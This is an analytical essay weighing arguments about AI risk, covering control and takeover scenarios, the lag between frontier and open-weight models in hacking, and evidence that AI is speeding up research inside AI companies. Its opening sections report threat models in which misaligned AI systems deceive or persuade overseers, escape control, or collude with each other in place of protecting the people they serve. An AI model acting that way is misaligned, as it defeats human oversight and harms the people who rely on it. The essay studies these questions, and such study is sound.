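The argument that control will eventually fail starts with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, which the AI Futures Project quotes. Mickens divides all computer security threats into Mossad (the Israeli intelligence service) and not-Mossad. He says a good password and some care with emails will probably protect you from not-Mossad, but nothing you do will protect your data if Mossad wants it.

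The AI Futures Project argues that ordinary computer security relies on three simplifying assumptions that a hostile superintelligence would violate. First, defenders know they can trust some parts of their own system, such as a spam filter. Second, attackers spend less effort on any one target than a hostile state could. Third, a hacker may escape arrest but cannot overturn the legal order that makes hacking a crime. Against a hostile superintelligence, defenders would face the problem that an intelligence agency has with disloyal officers, and alignment is the AI equivalent of ensuring that an officer is loyal.

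Control can still help in this view, and in one version of "AI 2027" a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. The AI Futures Project accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's methods might work indefinitely if AI remained as limited as they expect. It expects the methods to fail once AI is well above human level, but does not say at what point.

The analogy gives good reason to think that ordinary security would fail against a hostile adversary far more capable than its guards, but no reason to think that AI will be hostile or that capable. The AI Futures Project has to establish both of those claims separately. Intelligence agencies also don't depend on loyalty alone. Because they cannot read their officers' minds, they limit what each officer knows and can do, which is the principle of least privilege that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for AI. However, a disloyal officer is about as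 intelligent as the colleagues who watch him, and he cannot make a million copies of himself.

Using AI to guard AI raises the same problem of loyalty. The AI Futures Project objects that giving defenders powerful AI works against human attackers but not if the defenders' AI is misaligned too. In the worst ending of "AI 2027", the United States and China each rely on AI for protection against the other, and the two systems make a deal with each other instead of protecting them. The AI Futures Project concedes that a defence might be possible if some systems were aligned. Narayanan and Kapoor try to secure this by proposing that simpler and more reliable systems oversee more capable ones, but a simple overseer may not understand what the more capable system is doing.

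### Whether limits outside the system would hold

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly reply that many of the limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems". Rewriting its own code does not give a system a bank account, a licence to run a power station, or the results of an experiment that takes five years. They therefore do not expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence. In a footnote, they acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved.

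The words in brackets matter because only limits that already exist are a reason to expect less danger. If a limit should exist but doesn't, someone has to put it in place before a dangerous system appears, and the AI companies would need it first.

The AI Futures Project also doubts that the existing limits would last, since a company with superintelligence could use it to persuade officials to cut red tape. This is plausible for rules and permissions, because the people who enforce them can be persuaded or deceived. It does not apply to the time it takes to grow a cell culture or build a steel plant, so the frontier view needs a different argument for those limits.

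When 80,000 Hours asked Kokotajlo how much regulation, lobbying and human slowness would delay a superintelligence that wanted to build an army of robots, he replied, "Enormously. That's why it takes a whole year in AI 2027." He and his colleagues started from the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making aircraft and aircraft production grew by orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo then estimated how much faster a superintelligence could manage such a change. He reasoned that if Elon Musk builds up industry about twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk, and so at least four times as fast as the others. The team guessed about five times.

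Kokotajlo called this a guess, and it is a rough one. The wartime record shows that political will can move a large economy quickly. But Musk's lead over his rivals is weak evidence of how much faster than him anyone could go, because better management shortens some delays but not others. Building an army of robots might take one year or ten. The longer it took, the more chances people would have to notice and intervene, unless the system had persuaded them that the robots were for their benefit. In Kokotajlo's scenario, investors and governments want the robots too, for profit and military strength.

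### Concentration of power through unequal capability

Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy running. If enough of these people refuse, the dictator loses power. AI that could do all this work would remove the need for their cooperation. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that whoever controls all the AI systems "does not need humans".

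Kokotajlo thinks very few AI systems might be in charge. He imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three of its smartest models. Copies of one model share the same values, so he counts them as one mind. That gives between one and 15 minds, and he speaks of roughly ten deciding almost everything. Nobody will have chosen these minds' values unless alignment has been solved, in which case the values will be whatever the company or government in control wanted. "AI 2027" has an ending for each case. Rodriguez and Cox, who made a programme about the group's later work, summarise the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

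Slow diffusion can increase the danger that a group uses frontier AI to seize power. Such a group does not need everyone to use its AI, and it benefits if others have nothing comparable. Courts, newspapers, rival companies and opposition parties that still work with older tools would find it harder to discover what the group was doing, and harder to resist once they knew. The company at the frontier keeps this advantage during the years that hospitals and ministries spend learning to use AI.

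The argument assumes that one group gets far enough ahead and stays there. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate a lead of a few months, which would hardly be enough to take over a country at the pace of ordinary progress. It might be enough if AI had begun improving itself, so this argument depends on the same unproved step as the argument about misalignment. People would also keep some power for a while in Kokotajlo's account. He told 80,000 Hours that a company with superintelligence would at first pay millions of people to build its factories, and these people could still refuse.

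Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about concentrated power. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they consider a company so large that one accident with its AI might bring down civilisation, and they call this concentration a bigger problem than the accident. But they draw the opposite conclusion about who should have powerful AI. They write that preventing the concentration of power often means making powerful AI more widely available.

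Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, the policy of limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI. If many products depend on one model, a single flaw exposes them all, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Outside researchers also cannot study the best models closely if only a few companies can build them. Narayanan and Kapoor further argue that the policy tends to produce the powerful systems it is meant to prevent, because developers who do not trust users with safety decisions will leave those decisions to the AI and give it more private data and autonomy so that it can make them well.

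The AI Futures Project was surprised by the claim that spreading AI beyond anyone's control would make it easier for governments to respond to a shock. It argued that a government trying to tighten sanctions on terrorists quickly would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It favours rules for companies and agreements between countries, which it thinks would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment. It denied that it wanted to ban open models while leaving companies alone.

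This answer addresses misalignment better than it addresses concentration of power. Rules that slow every leading company may stop one from pulling ahead, but licences and agreements between governments also give a few officials more control over who may build AI. The group has since tried to address this with a newer proposal, which would delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries in the meantime, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

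Wide availability is also an incomplete safeguard because, as Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between availability and use implies, institutions may not use the models available to them. A court that can buy a powerful model but has not learned to use it is little better able to check a company that has learned to. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments speed up their own adoption where it lags, partly because basic functions may otherwise pass to less accountable private firms. But adoption takes time, and a criminal can use a newly available model at once. Wider access therefore makes a capability harder for a small group to monopolise, but also easier for a lone attacker to get.

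## The case that risk depends on how far defences lag behind capability

The damage a lone attacker can do with a newly available capability depends partly on how his targets prepared before he got it. People who hold the defence-lag view ask how long after the capability first appears the attacker gets it, and whether defenders can finish preparing in that time.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, responds to people who want to keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely. She agrees that AI could make it much easier to hack a power grid or release a new pathogen, that somebody will try, and that existing defences are unreliable. But she expects any given level of capability to become cheap and widely available, so she would use the time before that happens, which she calls an "adaptation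 buffer", to prepare.

### Why the first developer gives warning

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why there should be a buffer. Suppose a developer spends i dollars on training a model. Current hardware can do f_h(i) calculations for that money, and current algorithms turn those calculations into performance, so p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions rise over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so a given level of performance costs less to reach. Training a program to classify the images in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

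A fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A fixed budget also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect. They imagine a large AI company, a smaller firm and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some dangerous "Capability X". As costs fall, the large company is the first able to train one, followed by the smaller firm and then the individual, by which time the large company has a more capable model.

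Researchers can test the large company's models to learn what the others will be able to do later. This is more useful than an ordinary forecast because the capability already exists and defenders may be able to use it.

Toner separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. The frontier stays expensive, so a government can keep track of the few companies that reach it. The ability to help a novice attack a power grid is an example of a fixed level, and more and more people can reach it. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

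The warning can fail, though. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that developers may overlook a dangerous capability until the public, including criminals, has the model. A developer may also notice the capability and keep quiet. Pilz and colleagues say in one passage that the "critical period" for preparation starts when a developer discovers a capability, and in another that it starts when the developer discloses it, but a hospital can only start preparing after disclosure. Dangerous capabilities could also appear first outside large companies. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing used to train the language model GPT-3 in the same year. Pilz and colleagues think that similar specialised tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

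### An illustration with invented numbers

If defenders start preparing as soon as a capability first appears, they are exposed from the time attackers gain access to it until their preparations are finished. Suppose attackers gain access after four months. A software firm that needs two months to repair its product is never exposed. A hospital that needs 18 months to replace old equipment and retrain its staff is exposed for 14 months.

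Defenders may also start late. If they start s months after the capability appears, exposure lasts max(0, s + D − L) months. If they act on a forecast and start before the capability exists, s is negative.

| Case | Software firm (D = 2) | Hospital (D = 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders start at once, L = 4 | 0 months | 14 months |
| Defenders get access or warning three months late | 1 month | 17 months |
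| A thief takes the model after one month, L = 1 | 1 month | 17 months |
| The frontier system is itself the danger, L = 0 | 2 months | 18 months |
| Developers delay wider access by four months, L = 8 | 0 months | 10 months |
| Defenders start six months early, on a forecast | 0 months | 8 months |

Failing to warn defenders can leave them as exposed as theft of the model would. If a company guards its model for four months but warns nobody for the first three, a hospital has one month to prepare before that protection ends. It would have just as long if the company warned everybody at once but the model was stolen after a month.

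The last two rows correspond to the two ways Toner would lengthen the buffer. She supports limited efforts to delay the spread of a capability, including the existing practice of keeping new frontier models private for a while. She also wants better forecasts of specific dangers, and praises AI companies for running trials of how much their models help people make biological weapons. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

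The formula measures how long the hospital is exposed, not the damage. Fourteen months may pass without an attack, or a single attack may come on the first day. The formula also covers only one capability. If a new one appeared every six months, the hospital would finish preparing for the first just as the fourth arrived, and from the fourth month on it would always be exposed to at least one.

### What defenders can do with the time

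*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is about how to reduce D. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and who can access them. It divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, which apply at successive points on the way to a disaster.

One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a power grid. Avoidance makes the attack harder to attempt or more likely to be punished, for instance through agreements between countries to trace and prosecute the attackers. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for instance because the grid's operator has used AI to find and repair weaknesses in the grid. Remedy limits the harm from a successful attack, as when hospitals keep backup power and cities practise restarting the grid. Remedy matters most where D is far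 longer than L, because it reduces harm even if the defences are not ready.

Toner's suggestions for biology don't require AI. They include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many strains, and stockpiling protective equipment. She presents them as a sketch because she is not an expert in biosecurity.

Defenders can also use the frontier model itself. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leading companies could find software flaws before criminals can exploit them with weaker models. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access to a model. Even developers of open-weight models can do this before they publish the parameters. The Chinese company Z.ai gave selected security partners controlled access to its model GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

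Early access mostly helps organisations that can use it. The software firm in the illustration can use a frontier model on its own code, but the hospital has to wait for the repaired software and then install it. If the hospital spends two of its 18 months waiting for the firm, early access can save it two months at most. In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could help by giving defenders more time. They call existing industry efforts such as Project Glasswing important but insufficient, and would extend AI-assisted security testing to schools, hospitals and power grids.

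A security fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. The research group Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 was given security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A firm whose fixes become public before they reach users has to deliver them faster than before to be as safe as it was.

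The slowest part of D is often political. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. They list three obstacles: people do not share an understanding of the problem, institutions lack money or skill, and countries fail to coordinate. Narayanan and Kapoor add that resilience requires many agencies to work together, and that vetoes and procedures built up over decades have weakened the American government's ability to do this. They see this as one reason restrictions on AI companies look attractive, since the executive branch can impose them alone.

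### How long the lag has been

The usual way to estimate L is to compare closed models, which only their developers control, with open-weight models, whose safeguards attackers can remove. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than that of the model it was catching up with. An earlier analysis found an average lag of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

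These figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Epoch AI thinks they may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. The leading companies also do not always release their best models. When they hold one back, outsiders cannot measure the full lead, and defenders cannot use the extra months unless the company tells them what it has.

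The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, studied the lag in hacking alone. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested models in simulated networks, including a corporate network where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives the simulations less weight because there are few of them, and they have no active defenders.

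In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, the best of which was GLM-5.3, lagged the frontier in hacking by six to seven months. This doesn't show that the gap has widened since AISI's report, because the two groups used different tests and different models. L is a matter of months in both estimates. The four months used in the illustration is at the short end of the measured range for hacking. At the long end, seven months, the hospital would still be exposed for 11 months.

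Attackers may not need to wait for an open-weight model. Bernardi and colleagues point out that users can often get around a closed model's safeguards with carefully written requests, and that thieves can steal the model. Someone who has downloaded a model still needs computers to run it, but Toner wrote that what once required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip within a couple of years. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the delay was a year or less.

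These studies all measure L but not D. A government that wanted to know how exposed its hospitals are would have to find out how long they take to install a fix or replace a vulnerable machine, which it cannot learn by testing AI models.

### What an average gap hides

An average over many tests can hide capabilities in which open-weight models have caught up and others in which they are far behind. GLM-5.3 shows both. By Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, slightly ahead of the 83.8% scored by Anthropic's Mythos 5. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%, and in a six-hour trial it completed 130 attack-building tasks to Mythos 5's 247. On these figures, the buffer between frontier and open-weight models is gone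 for finding flaws, but some of it remains for exploiting them.

A short lag in months can also still mean a large gap in ability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. This is compatible with the four-month lag AISI reported, because two closed models released in April 2026 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the frontier as it stood before those jumps. AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match them. In July the two institutes tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it, too,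 significantly below the newest frontier models.

Neither lag helps much with biological weapons. AISI states that its results on hacking don't support conclusions about other capabilities. A model might also suddenly become useful to a novice, even if its average score rises smoothly. Pilz and colleagues make the same point about capabilities in general.

### Objections from both sides

Many who fear frontier capability will reply that a few months is too short to help. Toner largely concedes this for a world of very fast progress. She writes that she would not "particularly like our chances" if several new kinds of attack arrived within a few years, together with economic disruption and conflict between great powers. Even a single threat could develop faster than the defences, for example if somebody found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.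 She claims only that governments will do better by using the buffer than by trying to stop the spread of AI permanently.

Attackers also adapt to new defences. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic of open release who argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. If so, the hospital has to keep preparing, and D never ends. The same article reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Delaying open-weight models therefore lengthens L for attackers but may also lengthen D for defenders who rely on them.

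More time does not help if no defence exists. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable model may fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. They conclude that governments may have to restrict the spread of capabilities that strongly favour attackers.

Narayanan and Kapoor object in their 2026 essay that one technical breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could undo a strategy based on restricting access. L would then shrink sharply, and a society that had used the buffer to guard models instead of repairing its defences would be fully exposed. This is a reason not to rely on a longer L, but it strengthens the case for reducing D.

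The largest gap in the scheme is misalignment. Toner says that her argument does not cover the risk of AI taking over. People have long experience of dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none of machines more capable than themselves. If the first system with a capability is also the attacker, defenders get no warning from an earlier model. The formula then gives an exposure of D months, but even that may be too optimistic because nobody knows whether an adequate defence against such a system can be built. Pilz and colleagues add that a developer could hardly use a model for defence if it could not control the model.

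Some cases of misalignment do leave time to prepare defences. If the leading company recognises that a model would be uncontrollable and doesn't build it, there will be some months before others can. Bernardi and colleagues also apply their scheme to a gradual loss of control, in which companies, ministries and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. A government could forbid this in critical roles until the systems had proved trustworthy, much as it requires trials for new drugs. But Bernardi and colleagues also count research into making AI follow human wishes as a defence, which fits badly with their definition of adaptation as changing society while taking AI capabilities as given.

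### Whether this is a compromise

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against looking for a middle ground between their view and that of "AI 2027". They argue that each is a coherent account of how technology affects society, and that somebody who picks parts from both may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if they are wrong, they are probably completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

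This criticism does not apply to the defence-lag view, which is about misuse and does not include the claim that superintelligence is half likely or that control would half work. On misuse, the view is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's position than to the AI Futures Project's.

In the defence-lag view, slow institutions are a source of danger, a point neither camp emphasises. A hospital that takes years to adopt a useful AI system will probably take years to adopt a new defence as well. In the deployment view, the same slowness gives society time. The defence-lag view also implies that the same frontier advance can be harmless to a software firm and disastrous for a hospital, so a model has no single level of danger.

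The camps may disagree less about policy than they appear to. Toner reports that many people who call for nonproliferation say, when pressed, that they want a delay of a year or two to give defenders time to adapt, and that they worry at least as much about an AI takeover as about terrorists. Narayanan and Kapoor consider agreement on policy more important than agreement on beliefs. But a delay long enough for a software firm to adapt may do little for a hospital. People who expect a takeover also want the time for alignment research, which the hospital's preparations don't advance.

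## How fast AI is adopted, in the economy and inside AI companies

The deployment view and the defence-lag view both assume that institutions such as hospitals adopt new technology slowly. Surveys mostly support this for organisations, but the results depend heavily on whether a survey counts users, hours of use or effects on output. Staff at AI companies use new models before the public can. It is still unclear how much faster this makes their research, and whether a speed-up confined to a few laboratories can lead to catastrophe.

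### Users and hours of use

In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most of them used it rarely. The study behind this figure estimated that AI use took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the study in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay as evidence that adoption is slower than popular accounts suggest. The estimate predates the AI agents that write whole files of code, so it is a poor guide to programming today.

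The same study found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which only 20% of adults had adopted three years after the first mass-market product. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive and that the comparison ignores how many hours people used each technology. They think generative AI may even have spread more slowly by some measures. The AI Futures Project looks at the same numbers and denies that hours of use measure a technology's importance. It points out that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that a White House official could have got a set of tariff rates from a chatbot in one session.

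The hours people spend using AI at work are the right measure of its effect on productivity, because a tool that people use for one working hour in fifty cannot add much to national output. But hours are a poor measure of danger, since a bad decision may take only a minute. Low average use therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast for the economy, but it does not show that people keep AI away from important decisions.

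The significance of ChatGPT's early growth is also disputed. It reached 100 million users in about two months, and a widely shared chart compared this with the slower start of Facebook, Netflix and others. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call the chart misleading because social networks are of little use until one's friends have joined, and Netflix required a subscription. They also note that ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users a year later, which suggests that the first users were largely people trying it out of curiosity. Doubling in a year is still fast growth, though much slower than in the first two months.

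Narayanan, in remarks quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, said that fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users and fewer than 7% of paying users chose its "thinking" models on a given day. He concluded that adoption was limited mainly by how quickly people change their workflows and learn new skills. But use jumped after OpenAI automated the choice of model, which partly contradicts him, since the users had learned nothing new. Some of what looks like slow human adaptation is poor product design, which a company can fix in a day.

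Narayanan and Kapoor accept that adopting AI feels faster than adopting the internet did. In the 1990s, people waited years for computers to become affordable and often practised at work or at a friend's house first. Now a new AI capability appears in a product people already have, and they must decide at once whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think removing this wait has probably made diffusion slightly faster, though most people still decide against most uses.

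### Firms and output

Organisations have changed less than individuals. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. If both forecasts are right, their firms will need slightly less labour than they do now. National statistics were also consistent with a small effect. Thompson wrote in May 2026 that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and the number of radiologists, whose work many had expected AI to take over, was still rising.

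But figures from the AI Futures Project, mostly from 2025, suggest that AI is widely used in programming. In a survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, 62% of respondents already used AI to help them code. Microsoft's chief executive said that AI wrote 30% of the company's code. These figures are compatible with the executives' answers because they describe what individual workers do, while the executives described whole firms. A programmer who writes code twice as fast does not double the firm's sales if customers, lawyers or security reviewers take as long as before. Narayanan and Kapoor add that some gains cancel out. For example, if AI helps the lawyers on both sides of a case write more, neither side is better off and the court has more to read.

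A commentary in Fortune (2025) describes how AI projects stall inside companies. Managers add AI to an existing process without changing how the company makes decisions. Nobody has settled who is responsible for errors, so employees must decide for themselves when to rely on the system, and most would rather not make that decision. Early factory electrification stalled in much the same way.

Business surveys and output statistics can also miss benefits. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers asked people how much money they would want for giving up chatbots. The answers implied that users gain substantially more than AI companies earn in revenue. Even so, the premise of slow diffusion holds up well for organisations, and less well for individuals. It therefore supports the deployment view on accidents caused by institutions, but it is little evidence about a company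 whose product is AI.

### What AI companies report about themselves

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says its engineers wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites Anthropic's self-reported figure that Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from under 5% before the preview release of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

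OpenAI's figures show a similar change in less time. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart of the dollar value of the computing its researchers use on coding agents. The median researcher used almost nothing in February 2026, about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day by late August. Use jumped in late July, and Willison's best guess is that this was when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, OpenAI's researchers changed how they worked within weeks, before any customer had the model. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

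These numbers show that AI companies adopt AI much faster than hospitals do, as the AI Futures Project argues. But spending and lines of code measure how much AI the companies use, and a company could use AI heavily while its research still moves slowly. OpenAI hopes to build an AI researcher by March 2028, so by its own account it does not have one yet.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed outside account comes from METR, which worked with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, then published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving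 its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that guess is right, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, instead of 2 times. People remain in charge of the research and use the models mainly as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

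Estimates of the speed-up rose over the autumn. Anthropic put it at 1.5 or more in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and at 1.7 in its later documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who observed that the acceleration is visible only if one counts these internal models. Nobody could have detected it by watching public use of AI or testing the models on sale.

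There are several reasons to treat the doubling with caution. The index consists of tasks that a computer can grade, and Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports that METR acknowledged progress on "messy" tasks may be slower. The years before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the contrast. METR's own researchers disagreed about how to interpret the data. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

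In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, far above METR's figure of 2. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered quickly and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The gap resembles the one between enthusiastic programmers and unimpressed executives elsewhere in the economy. AI companies also have steps that AI does not speed up, such as waiting for an experiment to finish.

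The futurist Ramez Naam thinks that benchmark results in general give a false picture. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he used data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's work with AI. In this data, the tasks that AI completed reliably were much shorter than benchmarks and well-known forecasts imply. The length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% success at OpenAI also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario "AI 2027" had predicted. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, because Anthropic had not published comparable detail. His result and METR's could therefore both be right, if AI is speeding up well-defined work at Anthropic but still doing poorly on longer and vaguer tasks at its rivals.

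METR has also tested AI research outside the companies, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The contest's 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR set six AI models to work on an already highly optimised version, with budgets of up to $10,000, and The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. For comparison, METR estimated that human contestants spent about 16 hours on each further 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that failed.

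The contest may be an unusually hard test, because people had already found the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that can pick only the low-hanging fruit. The robot helps a great deal in a fresh orchard but is nearly useless in one that others have already picked over. If AI research keeps opening new areas where easy improvements remain, such agents could speed it up for a long time.

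### How strong the feedback has to be

In a research note, METR (2026) points out that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any case where a model's abilities help develop better models, while others reserve it for fully autonomous development or for growth that keeps getting faster. Self-improvement began years ago by the first definition but has not happened yet by the second. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

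Their model concerns algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing to train a model of a given ability. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models help researchers find further improvements. Against this, improvements may become harder to find as the easy ones run out. The acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

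Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Cunningham and colleagues set the first term at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled every year. They take the third term from Epoch AI's data, which imply that tripling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about seven points. With no new staff or chips, those seven points would have to triple research effort by themselves to keep up the old pace, and more than triple it to accelerate. Keeping the old pace therefore requires about 15% more research productivity for each point on the index.

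Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, tripling efficiency less than doubles research effort, so the feedback adds to progress but would fade without new inputs. They also say the gain has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is sensitive to its assumptions. The first row below is the paper's own calculation. The next two apply the same formula to higher estimates of algorithmic progress that the paper cites, and the last uses an invented figure for research effort.

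| Growth in efficiency per year | Growth in research effort per year | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 times | 23% |

If efficiency grows tenfold each year, the estimated gain of 9% is already above the threshold. But OpenAI's hundredfold increase in computing for coding agents makes it quite possible that research effort has grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, in which case the threshold is further away. They note that no company publishes how it divides its research budget between people, experiments and AI.

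Naam estimated in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' main figures, it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Both estimates rely mostly on public information, and the large gap between them suggests that nobody outside the companies can yet say how close the threshold is. Both also predate METR's report on Anthropic.

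The doubling that METR found does not settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares AI development to an epidemic, with a "reproduction number" for how many further improvements of the same size each improvement leads to. Progress can be rapid while this number is below one if companies keep adding money and chips, and the number can rise above one before anyone notices an acceleration.

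### Whether self-improvement bypasses slow adoption

People who hold the frontier view expect self-improvement to proceed inside AI companies no matter how slowly everyone else adopts AI. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the leading American laboratories' "effective workforces" will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, nearly all of them AI systems. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that progress could keep accelerating even if the supply of chips stopped growing. In the past, better algorithms have let researchers do more experiments and training runs on the same hardware.

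Smith also summarises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's comparison with mathematics. AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 2026, and Patel thinks AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence in trying many approaches. Smith describes the contrary case of the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last and that new ideas are probably getting harder to find.

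Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the bottlenecks to both building and deploying powerful AI lie outside AI systems. Tom Reed develops the point about building in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), where he argues that superintelligence would not necessarily arrive shortly after companies automate AI research. A system needs problems to practise on before it can become good at solving them, and Reed thinks these come only from slow and expensive contact with the real world. If he is right, a company that automated all its research would soon have a system that excels at AI research but is mediocre at running a hospital.

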